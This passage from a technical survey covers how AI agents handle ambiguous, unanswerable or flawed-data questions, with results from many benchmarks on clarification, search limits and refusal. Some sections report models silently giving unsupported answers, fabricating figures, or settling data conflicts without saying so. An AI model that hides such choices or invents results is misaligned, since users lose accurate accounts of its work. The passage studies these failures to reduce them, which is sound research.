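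The simulated user always recognized the right answer, though. A real employee looking at four similar columns of figures might choose the wrong one, and the experiment didn't count the time spent reading them. Showing every interpretation also requires more model calls, and is a poor option if each interpretation takes an hour to compute.

### Choosing a question by expected information gain

If the agent does ask, it should choose the question that will reduce its uncertainty the most. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, describe a way to calculate this. A model writes several candidate SQL queries and gives each a probability. The uncertainty over the candidates Y is their entropy, measured in bits:

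H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of asking about a choice X is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the user replies:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to reading "best customers" as total spending, 0.3 to number of orders and 0.2 to recent purchases. The entropy of this distribution is 1.49 bits.

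If the agent asks "By spend?", a yes removes all uncertainty. After a no, the probability is 0.6 for number of orders and 0.4 for recent purchases, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each reply has a probability of 0.5, so the average remaining entropy is 0.49 bits. The entropy before the question was 1.49 bits, so the information gain is 1.49 − 0.49 = 1.0 bit.

If the agent asks "By number of orders?", the answer is no with probability 0.7, which leaves 0.86 bits of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.60 bits, for an information gain of 0.88 bits.

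| Question | Gain | Average number of yes/no questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| "By spend?" | 1.0 bit | 1.5 |
| "By number of orders?" | 0.88 bits | 1.7 |
| "By recent purchases?" | 0.72 bits | 1.8 |

The agent should therefore ask about spending before the other two options. A single question that lists all three would be better still, because it would gain the full 1.49 bits. The calculation is more useful when a query has several separate ambiguities and the agent must choose which to raise.

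Qiu and colleagues give the example "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales." Their four candidate readings differ on the date, which columns to show, and whether to include the marketing department. Their formula assigns a gain of 0.72 bits to asking about marketing and 0.97 bits to asking about either the date or the columns. The date and column questions score the same even though the user probably cares much more about which employees are on the list than about which columns are shown. A developer could correct for this by weighting each reading by the harm of getting it wrong.

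After each reply, the system removes the candidates that don't fit and recalculates the probabilities. It stops when one candidate is likely enough or no differences remain.

They tested the method on 290 questions from the Spider collection for which the model's top candidate had a probability below 0.7:

| How the system chose what to ask about | Final SQL gave the correct result |
|---|---|
| At random | 70.1% |
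| The choice with the most probable value | 72.1% |
| Information gain, treating all readings as equally likely | 73.4% |
| Expected information gain | 76.6% |

The method leads the next best one by nine questions out of 290. On Spider 2.0, a harder collection, adding it to four existing systems raised the accuracy of each by about three percentage points, with the best system going from 24.9% to 27.9%. The paper also claims that the method needs fewer questions, but gives no counts.

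The method depends on the model proposing the right candidate readings. In Xu and colleagues' test, the model's five attempts at the same open request usually followed one reading. An agent that estimated probabilities from those attempts would give that reading a probability near 1 and not ask for clarification. Listing the readings in a separate call first should produce better candidates, though nobody has tested the two methods together.

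The system in *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) runs the SQL for each remaining interpretation of the query and uses the results to write a clarifying question. For the sales database, it might say that customer 1182 is first by spending but customer 407 is first by number of orders, and ask which ranking the employee wants. That question is easier to answer than "What do you mean by best?"

### Asking too much or too little

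*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a prompt tells a model to ask the user questions. A simulated user had a fixed list of preferences and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. The researchers counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions, and penalized irrelevant questions more heavily later in the conversation.

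The table shows the averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AMBROSIA. A clean conversation has none of the three problems.

| Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean conversations | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ambiguity | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36% | 66% |
| Ask when the query is ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17% | 62% |
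| Tuned instructions on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 45% | 69% |

Without instructions, GPT-5.4 almost always guessed. When told to ask, it made fewer than half as many wrong assumptions, but it kept asking about details that the user had already given or didn't care about. By default, Claude Opus 4.6 also guessed, and it made as many wrong assumptions on average as GPT-5.4.

Dutta and colleagues wrote the tuned prompt by having a coding agent review 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations and revise the instructions to prevent recurring mistakes. They repeated this with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared both times. The tuned prompt worked better than a general instruction to ask, but more than half of the conversations still had at least one problem.

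On ambiguous chart requests, the simple instruction to ask did almost as well as the tuned prompt, with 30% clean conversations compared with 32%. Those requests left more details open on average, so there was more worth asking about. All of the test queries were ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show how often either prompt would make a model question a clear request.

The sales template currently tells the agent to ask whenever one detail would settle the question. These results suggest a narrower rule, such as the following, which nobody has tested:

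```
IF THE QUESTION HAS SEVERAL READINGS
Answer up to three readings if you can compute them all. Label each one.
Ask if only the user knows the missing detail, if there are more than
three readings, or before any action you cannot undo. Ask one question
and list the options.
Do not ask about a detail that would not change the result or that the
user has already given.
If nobody can reply, use the most likely reading and state it first.
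Refuse instead if a wrong reading could do harm.
```

With this rule, the employee who asked about the best customers would get a ranking by spending and another by number of orders, without having to reply.

### After the user replies

*PRACTIQ* contains about 2,800 conversations about databases. In a typical one, the user asks a question, the assistant points out a problem, the user replies, and the assistant writes the SQL and explains the result. *PRACTIQ* creates most of these problems by changing the databases instead of the questions. For example, it replaces a stadium's "Capacity" column with "Standing Capacity" and "Seating Capacity", which makes a question about the maximum capacity ambiguous.

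For some questions like this, the assistant returns both columns without asking, which is an early form of answering every interpretation of a question. This is harder with other ambiguities, such as a question about "underage" patients, which needs an age limit. The assistant can't list every possible limit.

The best of the 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, identified the type of question 77% of the time when the prompt included three examples of each type and the relevant values from the database. SQL experts scored 88% on a sample. After the user clarified an ambiguous or unanswerable question, Claude's SQL was correct 71% of the time, compared with 79% for questions that were clear from the start.

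CLARITY, a 2026 benchmark by Sarwar and colleagues, also has fixed clarification dialogues, according to *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026). A fixed dialogue can test whether a model uses the user's reply correctly, but not whether the model's own question would have got a useful reply, so Dutta and colleagues used a simulated user.

Some errors after a clarification may come from how software passes on the user's reply. Many systems have a model rewrite the conversation as one new question. Xu and colleagues compared this with keeping the original request word for word and adding the user's choice as a single sentence. The models computed 81% of the intended readings correctly with the added sentence, 10.5 percentage points more than with the rewritten question. The rewrites usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column.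 For the sales agent, code could add "Rank by total spending" to the employee's original question.

### Training a model to answer, ask or refuse

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) trains a small model to decide how to respond instead of relying on a prompt. The model, a version of Mistral 7B, acts as a planner. It receives the question, facts extracted from a set of documents, and lists of what is known and what is missing. It should answer if nothing is missing, ask if the user could supply what is missing, and otherwise refuse. By this rule, the agent should ask about "best customers" but refuse the return-rate question, because an employee is unlikely to know which orders came back.

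The planner only chooses the action, and a separate prompt produces the reply. For a refusal, code first selects one of three reasons: the question is too vague, the documents cover the subject but not this question, or the needed information is absent. The model then puts that reason into words. This is sensible because the models in PremiseSQL often refused for the wrong reason when given a strong warning. But it can't correct a bad decision by the planner. When asked for Iceland's GDP, the planner found facts about the country's location and nickname and chose to answer, and the system made up a figure.

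On 5,218 test questions, the planner's combined precision and recall scores were 71% for answering, 63% for refusing and 33% for asking. It chose the right action for 78% of single questions but only 26% of those in a conversation. Baidya blames the 512-token input limit, which often cut off earlier messages.

Some of the training examples also seem to teach the wrong behavior. In one, the user asks how an album sold, and the model replies, "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?", which is what the user wanted to know. Many of the "ask" examples came from a dataset in which the questions had answers and the labels only invited a follow-up. This may help explain the low score.

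Baidya concludes that a model has to learn this decision in training, because the best untrained system averaged 35% across the three actions, compared with 56% for the planner. But the two scores come from different test sets. The planner's input also revealed part of the decision, since the list of missing information was always empty when the correct action was to answer. All the untrained systems used the same 7B model, whereas prompts alone have greatly changed how often larger models such as GPT-5 refuse. Separating the decision from the wording of the reply is still a useful design, and developers can do it with any model.

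## Deciding when to stop searching for evidence

A database agent can read the whole schema to establish that no column records returns, but an agent that searches documents has no complete list of what the documents contain. Suppose the sales company adds a tool that searches its internal documents, and an employee asks, "How long do wholesale customers have to return an order?" If the agent finds nothing, the company may have no policy, the agent may have searched for "return" when the policy uses "refund", or the agent may lack permission to read the document.

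*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that many search tools return the closest passages in the index instead of an empty result, whether or not any of those passages contains the answer.

A failed search is weak evidence that the answer is missing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the documents contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. After n failed searches, the chance that the documents contain it is

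0.8 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence exists, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The probability that it exists falls to 67% after one failed search, 33% after three and 11% after five. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent. Five queries with almost the same wording will probably fail for the same reason, so they count for little more than one.

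Agents can also stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write documentation, cites a finding that in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence. A stopping rule therefore also has to cover when to continue.

### The search loop

Each round of a search has four steps:

1. Write a query for one fact that the question needs.
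2. Read the results.
3. Check whether a passage states that fact. A passage on the same subject is not enough.
4. If one does, look for the next fact or answer. If none does, search again with different terms, or refuse after a set number of failures.

*RAGShaper* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates training data for search agents, with misleading documents that the agent has to reject. The prompt for evaluating the trained agents tells them to split complex questions into simpler queries and to rephrase a query if the results are irrelevant. After more than five attempts without relevant information, the agent should "admit that the information is missing from the knowledge base".

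The prompt that produced the training examples instead tells the agent to answer from its own knowledge after several failed rounds and to mention this in its reasoning. But the final answer goes between special tags and can be only a few words long, so a program that extracts it will lose the warning. Tao and colleagues also kept only examples with correct answers, so no example teaches a model to refuse. Their tests compare the agents' answers with reference answers and don't show whether the limit in the evaluation prompt worked.

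For the sales company's documents, the rule could look like this (nobody has tested this wording):

```
WHEN YOU SEARCH DOCUMENTS
List the facts you need, in order. Search for one fact at a time.
After each search, check whether a passage states that fact.
If none does, search again with different terms.
Stop after five searches in a row that add nothing, or as soon as a
reliable document shows that the fact is unavailable.
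When you stop, name the fact you did not find and list your queries.
Do not claim that the fact does not exist.
```

The list of queries lets the employee spot a bad search. Someone who sees that the agent tried only "return" can suggest "refund".

### Do models follow a limit?

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule. Their agents had eight actions to answer a question from a small set of paragraphs. In some runs, every search returned an unrelated paragraph. Stopping meant answering from memory, so the results show whether agents stop searching but not whether they refuse to answer.

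When asked about each result separately, the agents called 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

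Two of the four open models and Haiku partly followed a written rule to answer after five useless results in a row. The other two open models answered early regardless of what they had found. The smaller models didn't reliably stop even when the prompt showed a running count of useless results. The rule worked for every model once software did the counting and left answering as the only option. A limit written into a template is therefore more reliable when code also enforces it.

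### Measuring wasted search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) examines searches that can't improve the reply. Its dataset, OverSearchQA, has 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones that are similar in subject and length. Each unanswerable question has an unknown answer, a false premise or missing details. Nine models answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question.

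Their measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is the total cost of all the questions divided by the number of correct responses, including correct refusals. The cost of one question is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

An agent that writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches twice has a cost of 200 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,500. If every question has this cost and the agent gets 60% right, its TPC is 1,500 / 0.6 = 2,500.

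The weight for searches looks too low. At the prices the paper cites, $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. If so, the TPC figures understate the cost of over-searching.

In one test, the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy across both kinds of question rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a limit of three, then stayed at about 60%. TPC rose from 722 to 9,120 over the full range, and refusal recall fell from 52% to 46%.

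### Search can make refusal less likely

These are the averages for the nine models:

| Kind of question | Correct answers, without → with search | Refusal recall, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 41% → 60% | 65% → 60% |
| False premise | 51% → 65% | 70% → 61% |
| Missing details | 74% → 81% | 28% → 22% |
| All | 55% → 69% | 54% → 48% |

(The paper gives overall recall without search as 54.7%, but the nine models' figures average 53.6%.)

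Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose recall fell from 61% to 28%. Without that model, average recall falls only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and it doesn't fall on questions with unknown answers. Search still lowers recall by about four points on each of the other two kinds of question.

In one case, Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without searching, it replied that nobody had ever established a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania, treating the speculation it had found as an answer.

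GPT-4o-mini became less likely to refuse an unanswerable question after it had handled several answerable ones in the same conversation. A developer who tests a template only on single questions would miss this effect.

### Evidence that the answer is unavailable

Xie and colleagues also sorted the retrieved documents by whether they supported an answer or indicated that the question had none. Six models refused only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, but 89–99% when every document indicated that there was none. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer.

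This comparison may exaggerate their effect, because a question that people have publicly debunked may be easier to recognize anyway. To test the effect more directly, the researchers added ten generated documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable. Average recall rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the new documents ranked too low or that ordinary ones outnumbered them. A company page stating "We do not record returns" could still be useful if the search tool ranks it highly.

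The search tool itself can also report that a search failed. Chandradevan and colleagues ran 557 questions against a Wikipedia index from which they had removed the answers. In one condition, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table shows average refusal recall.

| Models | Ordinary results | Ordinary results and a refusal instruction in the system prompt | Message from the search tool |
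|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 32% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1% | 17% | 3% |

The first three models mostly accepted the message. Sonnet and Opus answered from memory, and 39% of their replies were correct without any supporting passage. If they answered a question about a company's return policy the same way, they would probably fabricate the answer.

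The message has to replace the results. When the tool put a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, recall barely changed.

In this experiment, the tool always had the information that the answer was absent. A simple detector based on search scores, set to interrupt at most 5% of answerable questions, detected only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one collection and 37% in the other. An LLM judge detected 61% and 71%, but it also blocked 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

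### Three prompts that reduced over-searching

Xie and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt with six models. The first was a short notice that the question might be unanswerable, with an instruction to explain why and reply "I don't know" if it was. The second added five worked examples. The third was a separate step in which the model classified the question as answerable or not before answering.

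| Prompt | Correct answers | Refusal recall | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Notice | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Notice and examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate classification | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

All three raised recall by at least ten percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers by less than two. If 200 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the notice with examples would add about 26 correct refusals and lose about 14 correct answers.

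The best prompt depended on the model. For Qwen3-235B, the notice alone raised recall from 52.5% to 68.8%, while the notice with examples raised it only to 59.9%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the notice lowered correct answers by 5.5 points, and adding examples made the drop smaller. None of the prompts included a search limit, so the results don't show what an agent does after several failures.

### An unanswerable step inside a longer question

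An employee might ask, "How many orders came from the region with the highest return rate?" The agent can count the orders in any region, but it can't tell which region has the highest return rate.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions built from links between Wikipedia pages. Each question takes two to five steps, with an unanswerable step at the beginning, middle or end. Ten models could search up to eight times. They were given no instruction to refuse, so the results show their default behavior. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, and correcting a false premise also counted as a refusal.

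| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41% | 43% | 51% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 27% | 47% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 25% | 73% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37% | 24% | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 17% | 35% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | 14% | 36% | 50% |

Search lowered the share of correct refusals for nine of the ten models, but it didn't always increase fabrication. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 64% of the questions without search and 35% with it. In almost half of its runs with search, it used all eight searches and gave no reply, and the researchers didn't ask for one at that point. A final instruction to answer or name the missing fact might have turned some of these runs into refusals.

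Every model did best when the unanswerable step came last. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 39% of those questions, compared with 17% when the step came first and 8% when it came in the middle. This is probably because later steps give the agent something else to search for. One question asked for the official language of the country that will host the 2050 Olympics. Nobody knows the host, but two models spent all their searches on future hosts and languages. Listing the facts in order, as in the search rule above, is meant to expose such a step early.

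When the models refused, they gave the right reason 85–98% of the time. *HopRefusalBench* concludes that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because in 40–59% of the runs that ended with a reply, the agent neither found nor stated enough evidence to justify refusing.

In other runs, the agent found evidence that the question had no answer but explained it away. One question asked when the author of the *Principia Mathematica* had his first number-one pop hit. After its first search, GPT-5.4 had enough evidence to conclude that Isaac Newton had no pop hits, but it wrote another 15,248 tokens and answered with the release date of "Magic" by Olivia Newton-John.

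As in PremiseSQL, models correctly refused most often when questions had false premises (17–59%) and least often when details were missing (1–12%). The benchmark has no answerable questions, so it can't measure how many valid queries a more cautious agent would refuse. In a manual check of 89 questions, nine failed at least one of the main quality criteria.

### Refusing when the retrieved text lacks the answer

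In many company systems, software retrieves the documents and puts them in the prompt, so the model only has to decide whether they are sufficient. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision with 983 Chinese-language cases based on queries from company logs, in fields such as law, medicine and energy. In 227 cases, the documents covered the right subject but lacked the answer. The researchers created 215 of these gaps because few occurred naturally in the logs.

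Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 13 models, refusing in 42.7% of the 227 cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused in 6.6%. Reasoning helped, as the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 18 points higher than the standard version.

Some prompts included rules for handling evidence, such as reporting gaps, citing sources or pointing out conflicts. Only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often with these rules (157 cases) than without them (69 cases), but the rules helped all 13 recognize contradictory documents. A contradiction is visible in the text, while detecting a gap requires checking that none of the documents contains the answer.

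This is weaker evidence against refusal instructions than it seems, because Miao and colleagues compared different questions and did not assign the rules at random. A prompt that required citations could also count as having rules even if it didn't mention missing information. The over-searching study compared prompts on the same questions and found that a short notice raised recall by ten points.

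Prompt length may also explain part of the difference. The EnterpriseRAG queries came with an average of eight requirements on things such as role, format and style. In the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model met 84% of the individual requirements but all of them in only 27% of its responses. A refusal instruction that works by itself could easily fail when it is one of eight, so developers should test it in the agent's full prompt.

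## Missing and conflicting data in spreadsheets and files

When an agent works with spreadsheets, it usually writes code to read the files, looks at the result and writes more code. A check at the start can confirm that the files exist and have the right columns, but the agent may not find missing values until it has working code. Like the SQL that counted negative amounts as returns, that code can run without an error and give a result the data doesn't support.

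Suppose an employee gives the sales agent the Q3 orders and a spreadsheet of monthly targets, and asks, "Which region missed its Q3 target by the most?" The column names match, but one cell is blank:

| Region | Q3 orders | July target | August target | September target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 412,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| West | 388,500 | 130,000 | (blank) | 130,000 |

The agent would probably add up the targets with pandas, a Python library for tables. Its sum function skips blank cells by default, so West's target would come to 260,000. West would seem to have beaten that target by 128,500, and the agent would name East, which missed by 8,000. But if West's August target was really 140,000, West missed by 11,500 and the answer is wrong.

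### Seven ways to break an evidence path

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, describe a supported answer as the end of an evidence path that starts at the question. For each step k, Fₖ is 1 if the data for that step are accurate, sufficient and consistent, and Rₖ is 1 if the model can take the step correctly. The agent can reach a supported answer only if

F₁R₁ × F₂R₂ × … × FₙRₙ = 1

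In the example, the agent has to total the orders, total the targets and compare them. The blank cell makes F₂ zero, so the product is zero however well the agent handles the other steps. Python reports an error when code cannot run, but not when F₂ is zero.

The researchers took answerable questions from two public collections, AIDABench-QA (mostly Excel workbooks) and DABench (mostly CSV files, which store tables as plain text). They created 1,205 unanswerable tasks by disrupting the evidence needed to answer them in one of seven ways. The last column below shows how often the eight tested models failed to give a valid refusal on AIDABench-QA, calculated from the paper's failure shares and task counts.

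| What changed | Example | Tasks | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed column is missing | A question about total scores, with no total score column | 396 | 72% |
| Needed values are blank | A supplier with a number of transactions but no amount | 282 | 78% |
| A needed file is missing | A comparison of two lists of people, with only one list | 32 | 65% |
| Evidence for a later step is missing | The best-selling cars and their battery brands, with no battery brand column | 121 | 79% |
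| Labels that organize the data are missing | Ten monthly sheets merged into one, with no month column | 18 | 95% |
| Records conflict | The same product listed twice, with launch quantities of 43 and 25 | 148 | 99% |
| Two different columns have the same heading | Two columns called "Total Score" | 208 | 98% |

For the first kind, the researchers sometimes reworded the question to require a column that had never existed. For the other six, they changed only the files.

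### Half a point for a partial refusal

Each model could run Python and system commands in a sandbox. An LLM judge then compared its final answer with the reason why the task had no answer, and gave one of three scores:

- **Full refusal, 1 point.** The model declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and reports no result.
- **Partial refusal, 0.5 points.** The model mentions the problem but still gives a speculative or substitute result.
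- **No refusal, 0 points.** The model answers as usual, refuses for the wrong reason or returns nothing usable.

The overall score is the average of a model's scores on DABench and AIDABench-QA. On DABench, GPT-5.5 fully refused 20.06% of the tasks and partially refused 10.26%. Partial refusals count half, so its score was 20.06 + 10.26 / 2 = 25.19%. It scored 23.22% on AIDABench-QA, so its overall score was 24.21%, the highest of the eight models.

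| Model | Full refusal, AIDABench-QA | Full refusal, DABench | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 20.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.6% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0% | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.8% | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.3% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 6.0% |

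A response earns half a point if it mentions the problem but still gives an unsupported figure, so a model that did this every time would score 50%, twice GPT-5.5's score.

Of the AIDABench-QA responses without a valid refusal, 74.8% were silent unsupported answers, in which the model gave a result without indicating a problem. The rest included runs in which the model noticed the gap but carried on, ran out of steps or returned nothing usable.

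### Why conflicts are harder to catch than gaps

Across both collections, models scored 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted. This is the reverse of the pattern in PremiseSQL, where models noticed almost every question whose conditions contradicted each other. The difference probably comes from where the conflict is. A contradiction within a question is visible in one sentence, while two conflicting rows may be thousands of rows apart. A missing column also causes an error when the code tries to read it, but conflicting rows don't, so the agent can add them up like any others.

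When a product was listed twice with different launch quantities, Claude Sonnet 5 added both and reported a total of 1,176. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which quantity was right.

Models sometimes found a conflict and settled it without evidence. In one task, a user asked for the average performance score of a group of outsourced workers and the shares of high and low performers. The original workbook had a "Total Score" column and a "Dimension Score 1" column, each with 619 values. The researchers renamed the second one "Total Score" as well. GPT-5.5 went through these steps:

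1. It loaded the sheet with pandas, which labels a repeated heading by adding a number, so the columns became "Total Score" and "Total Score.1".
2. It compared the two columns and found that they differed in 399 rows.
3. It chose "the column explicitly named 'Total Score'", although both columns had that name in the file.
4. It reported an average of 3.93, with 58.48% high performers and 1.78% low performers, and didn't mention the second column.

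The other column gives an average of 3.96 but 69.79% high performers. Someone who checked only that the average looked reasonable would not notice the problem. GPT-5.5 may have picked the right column, but a reader of its answer could not know that it had made a choice. After step 2, it should have asked which column to use.

Other models filled gaps with the closest substitute. When one of two lists of people was missing, Qwen3.6-27B detected this but still reported that zero people appeared on both. When the month of each record was missing, GPT-5.5 grouped employees by the month they were hired, which answers a different question.

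### Limits of the benchmark

Some of the tasks may still have an answer. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed the number of required checks at each site, but the researchers had deleted that column. The workbook still listed each site's completed checks and completion rate. If the rate is completed checks divided by required checks, the agent could recover most of the deleted column by dividing completed checks by the rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the number of submitted checks instead, which was wrong whether or not the column could be recovered, but a refusal might not have been the best response.

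Shi and colleagues tried to remove such tasks. An LLM checked each candidate task, then ten human experts reviewed the candidates and kept a task only if at least 90% of their votes were for "valid". The paper describes the LLM's check as independent of the editing records, but the printed prompt for unanswerable tasks includes the edit summary and the expected refusal, so the check was probably less strict than that description suggests.

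The scoring can also be stricter than a user would be. In the task with the missing supplier amount, Gemini averaged the 20 amounts it had. Many analysts would do the same and add a note that the amount for one of the 21 suppliers was missing. Gemini's mistake was leaving out the note, but an answer with the note would still have earned only half a point.

The benchmark doesn't measure false refusals separately. In another 1,135 tasks, the researchers rearranged a table or added irrelevant data without changing the answer. Counting only questions each model had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 9.1%. A failure could be a refusal or a wrong answer, so GPT-5.5's greater caution may or may not explain its extra failures. Every model did worst when the table contained extra rows marked as totals, samples or simulated data, which it should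 have ignored.

### An unpublished prompt

The low scores are weak evidence about whether refusal instructions work, because the paper doesn't include the prompt that the tested models received. Its appendix contains only the prompts used to build and check the tasks. All eight models received the same task prompt, but it may not have mentioned refusing.

According to the paper's discussion section, prompts that warn of possible data faults can significantly improve scores, especially for stronger models, but the scores remain low. The section gives no figures, so a developer can't tell whether such a warning raises GPT-5.5's score from 24% to 30% or to 60%, or how many valid questions the model would stop answering correctly.

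The eight models average about 12%, which is closer to the PremiseSQL score for withholding SQL when models get no warning (17.7 out of 100) than to the score when they get a mild one. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the 24% is not good evidence that a frontier model ignores a clear instruction to refuse.

### Continuing after a failed check

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on prompting in *DMAIC-Bench* because they published their instructions and compared several versions. The benchmark is named after a method for improving industrial processes (define, measure, analyze, improve, control). It has 97 tasks in which the agent requests data in batches, and the result of one analysis determines whether the next is valid.

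In one case, inspectors on an electronics assembly line accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the company must keep rejects at or below 2%. The agent first has to check whether the inspectors are reliable, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the first study, the least reliable inspector had a kappa of 0.46 against the answer key. The company rewrote the inspection criteria, but a second study reached only 0.55. The benchmark requires 0.60, which the agent isn't told. The correct response is to stop and report that nobody can yet judge the boards reliably by eye.

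GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria "did **not** establish a reliable measurement system". It still analyzed the inspectors' decisions, labeling the analysis provisional, and reported that they had rejected 1.25% of 10,000 boards, which seems to meet the 2% requirement. All 13 agents in the study calculated the second kappa correctly and continued.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have continued because the task asked them how the current reject level compared with the requirement.

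Each of the benchmark's 40 decision points has two versions, one in which the data permit the next analysis and one in which they rule it out. Agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should continue, but only 19% of the time when they should stop or switch to another analysis. In 272 of the cases where they should have stopped or switched, agents reported the correct value of the failed check, but they still made the wrong choice in 201 of them.

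These figures count any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent warns against using it. Experts who reviewed a sample of 60 decisions found a smaller difference. They judged 75% of decisions correct when the agent should have continued and 50% when it should have held back. In the cases where it should have held back, they estimated that 47% of reports relied on invalid evidence. Reliance on invalid evidence matters more to a user, since a calculation that the report doesn't use does little harm.

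### Telling an agent that it may stop

The ordinary instructions don't say that stopping early is acceptable. A second version adds a paragraph stating that a project counts as complete if it stops at a failed check, that continuing earns nothing, and that a report "is not penalised for being short".

With this permission, GPT-6 Astra held back in 79% of the cases where it should have, up from 23%, but it continued in only 67% of the cases where it should have, down from 82%. Each run of the benchmark has 52 cases where the agent should hold back and 248 where it should continue, so GPT-6 Astra gained about 29 correct decisions and lost about 37. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% at holding back without becoming worse at continuing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23% at holding back, and 12 of the 13 agents remained below 50%.

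The researchers then tested five versions of the instructions on 32 tasks, with three attempts at each. They used GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the models that permission had affected most and least. In each cell, the first figure is the share of correct decisions to hold back, and the second is the share of correct decisions to continue.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
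| Ordinary | 21% / 81% | 19% / 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% / 70% | 19% / 79% |
| The same permission in other words | 70% / 73% | 28% / 82% |
| A rule about failed checks | 33% / 40% | 44% / 77% |
| The rule, with automatic reminders | 47% / 50% | 49% / 81% |

The rule prohibits any analysis whose precondition has failed and lists four preconditions, such as showing that a measurement is reliable before interpreting it. It helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro with almost no downside, but GPT-6 Astra made only half as many correct decisions to continue. Permission helped GPT-6 Astra but had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rephrasing the permission made little difference to GPT-6 Astra.

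A program used values the agent had entered to tell it whether each precondition held. These reminders may have helped slightly more than the rule alone, but the further five-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be due to chance.

A smaller test on genetics data suggests that a template should also state what a failed check rules out. Three GPT models received either thresholds alone or thresholds with their consequences, such as a rule that researchers can't compare patients and controls of different ancestry. The models correctly held back in 20 of 24 cases with the consequences and 17 of 24 without them. On the ancestry check, they did so in 4 of 6 cases with the consequences and 0 of 6 without them.

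### Withheld data

DMAIC-Bench also includes 12 tasks that test whether an agent admits that data are missing. In these tasks, the program that supplies the data returns a message that one batch, or one value in it, does not exist. The agent is instructed not to invent the missing data and to state in its report what is missing. It can still solve the rest of the task, so the right response is a partial answer.

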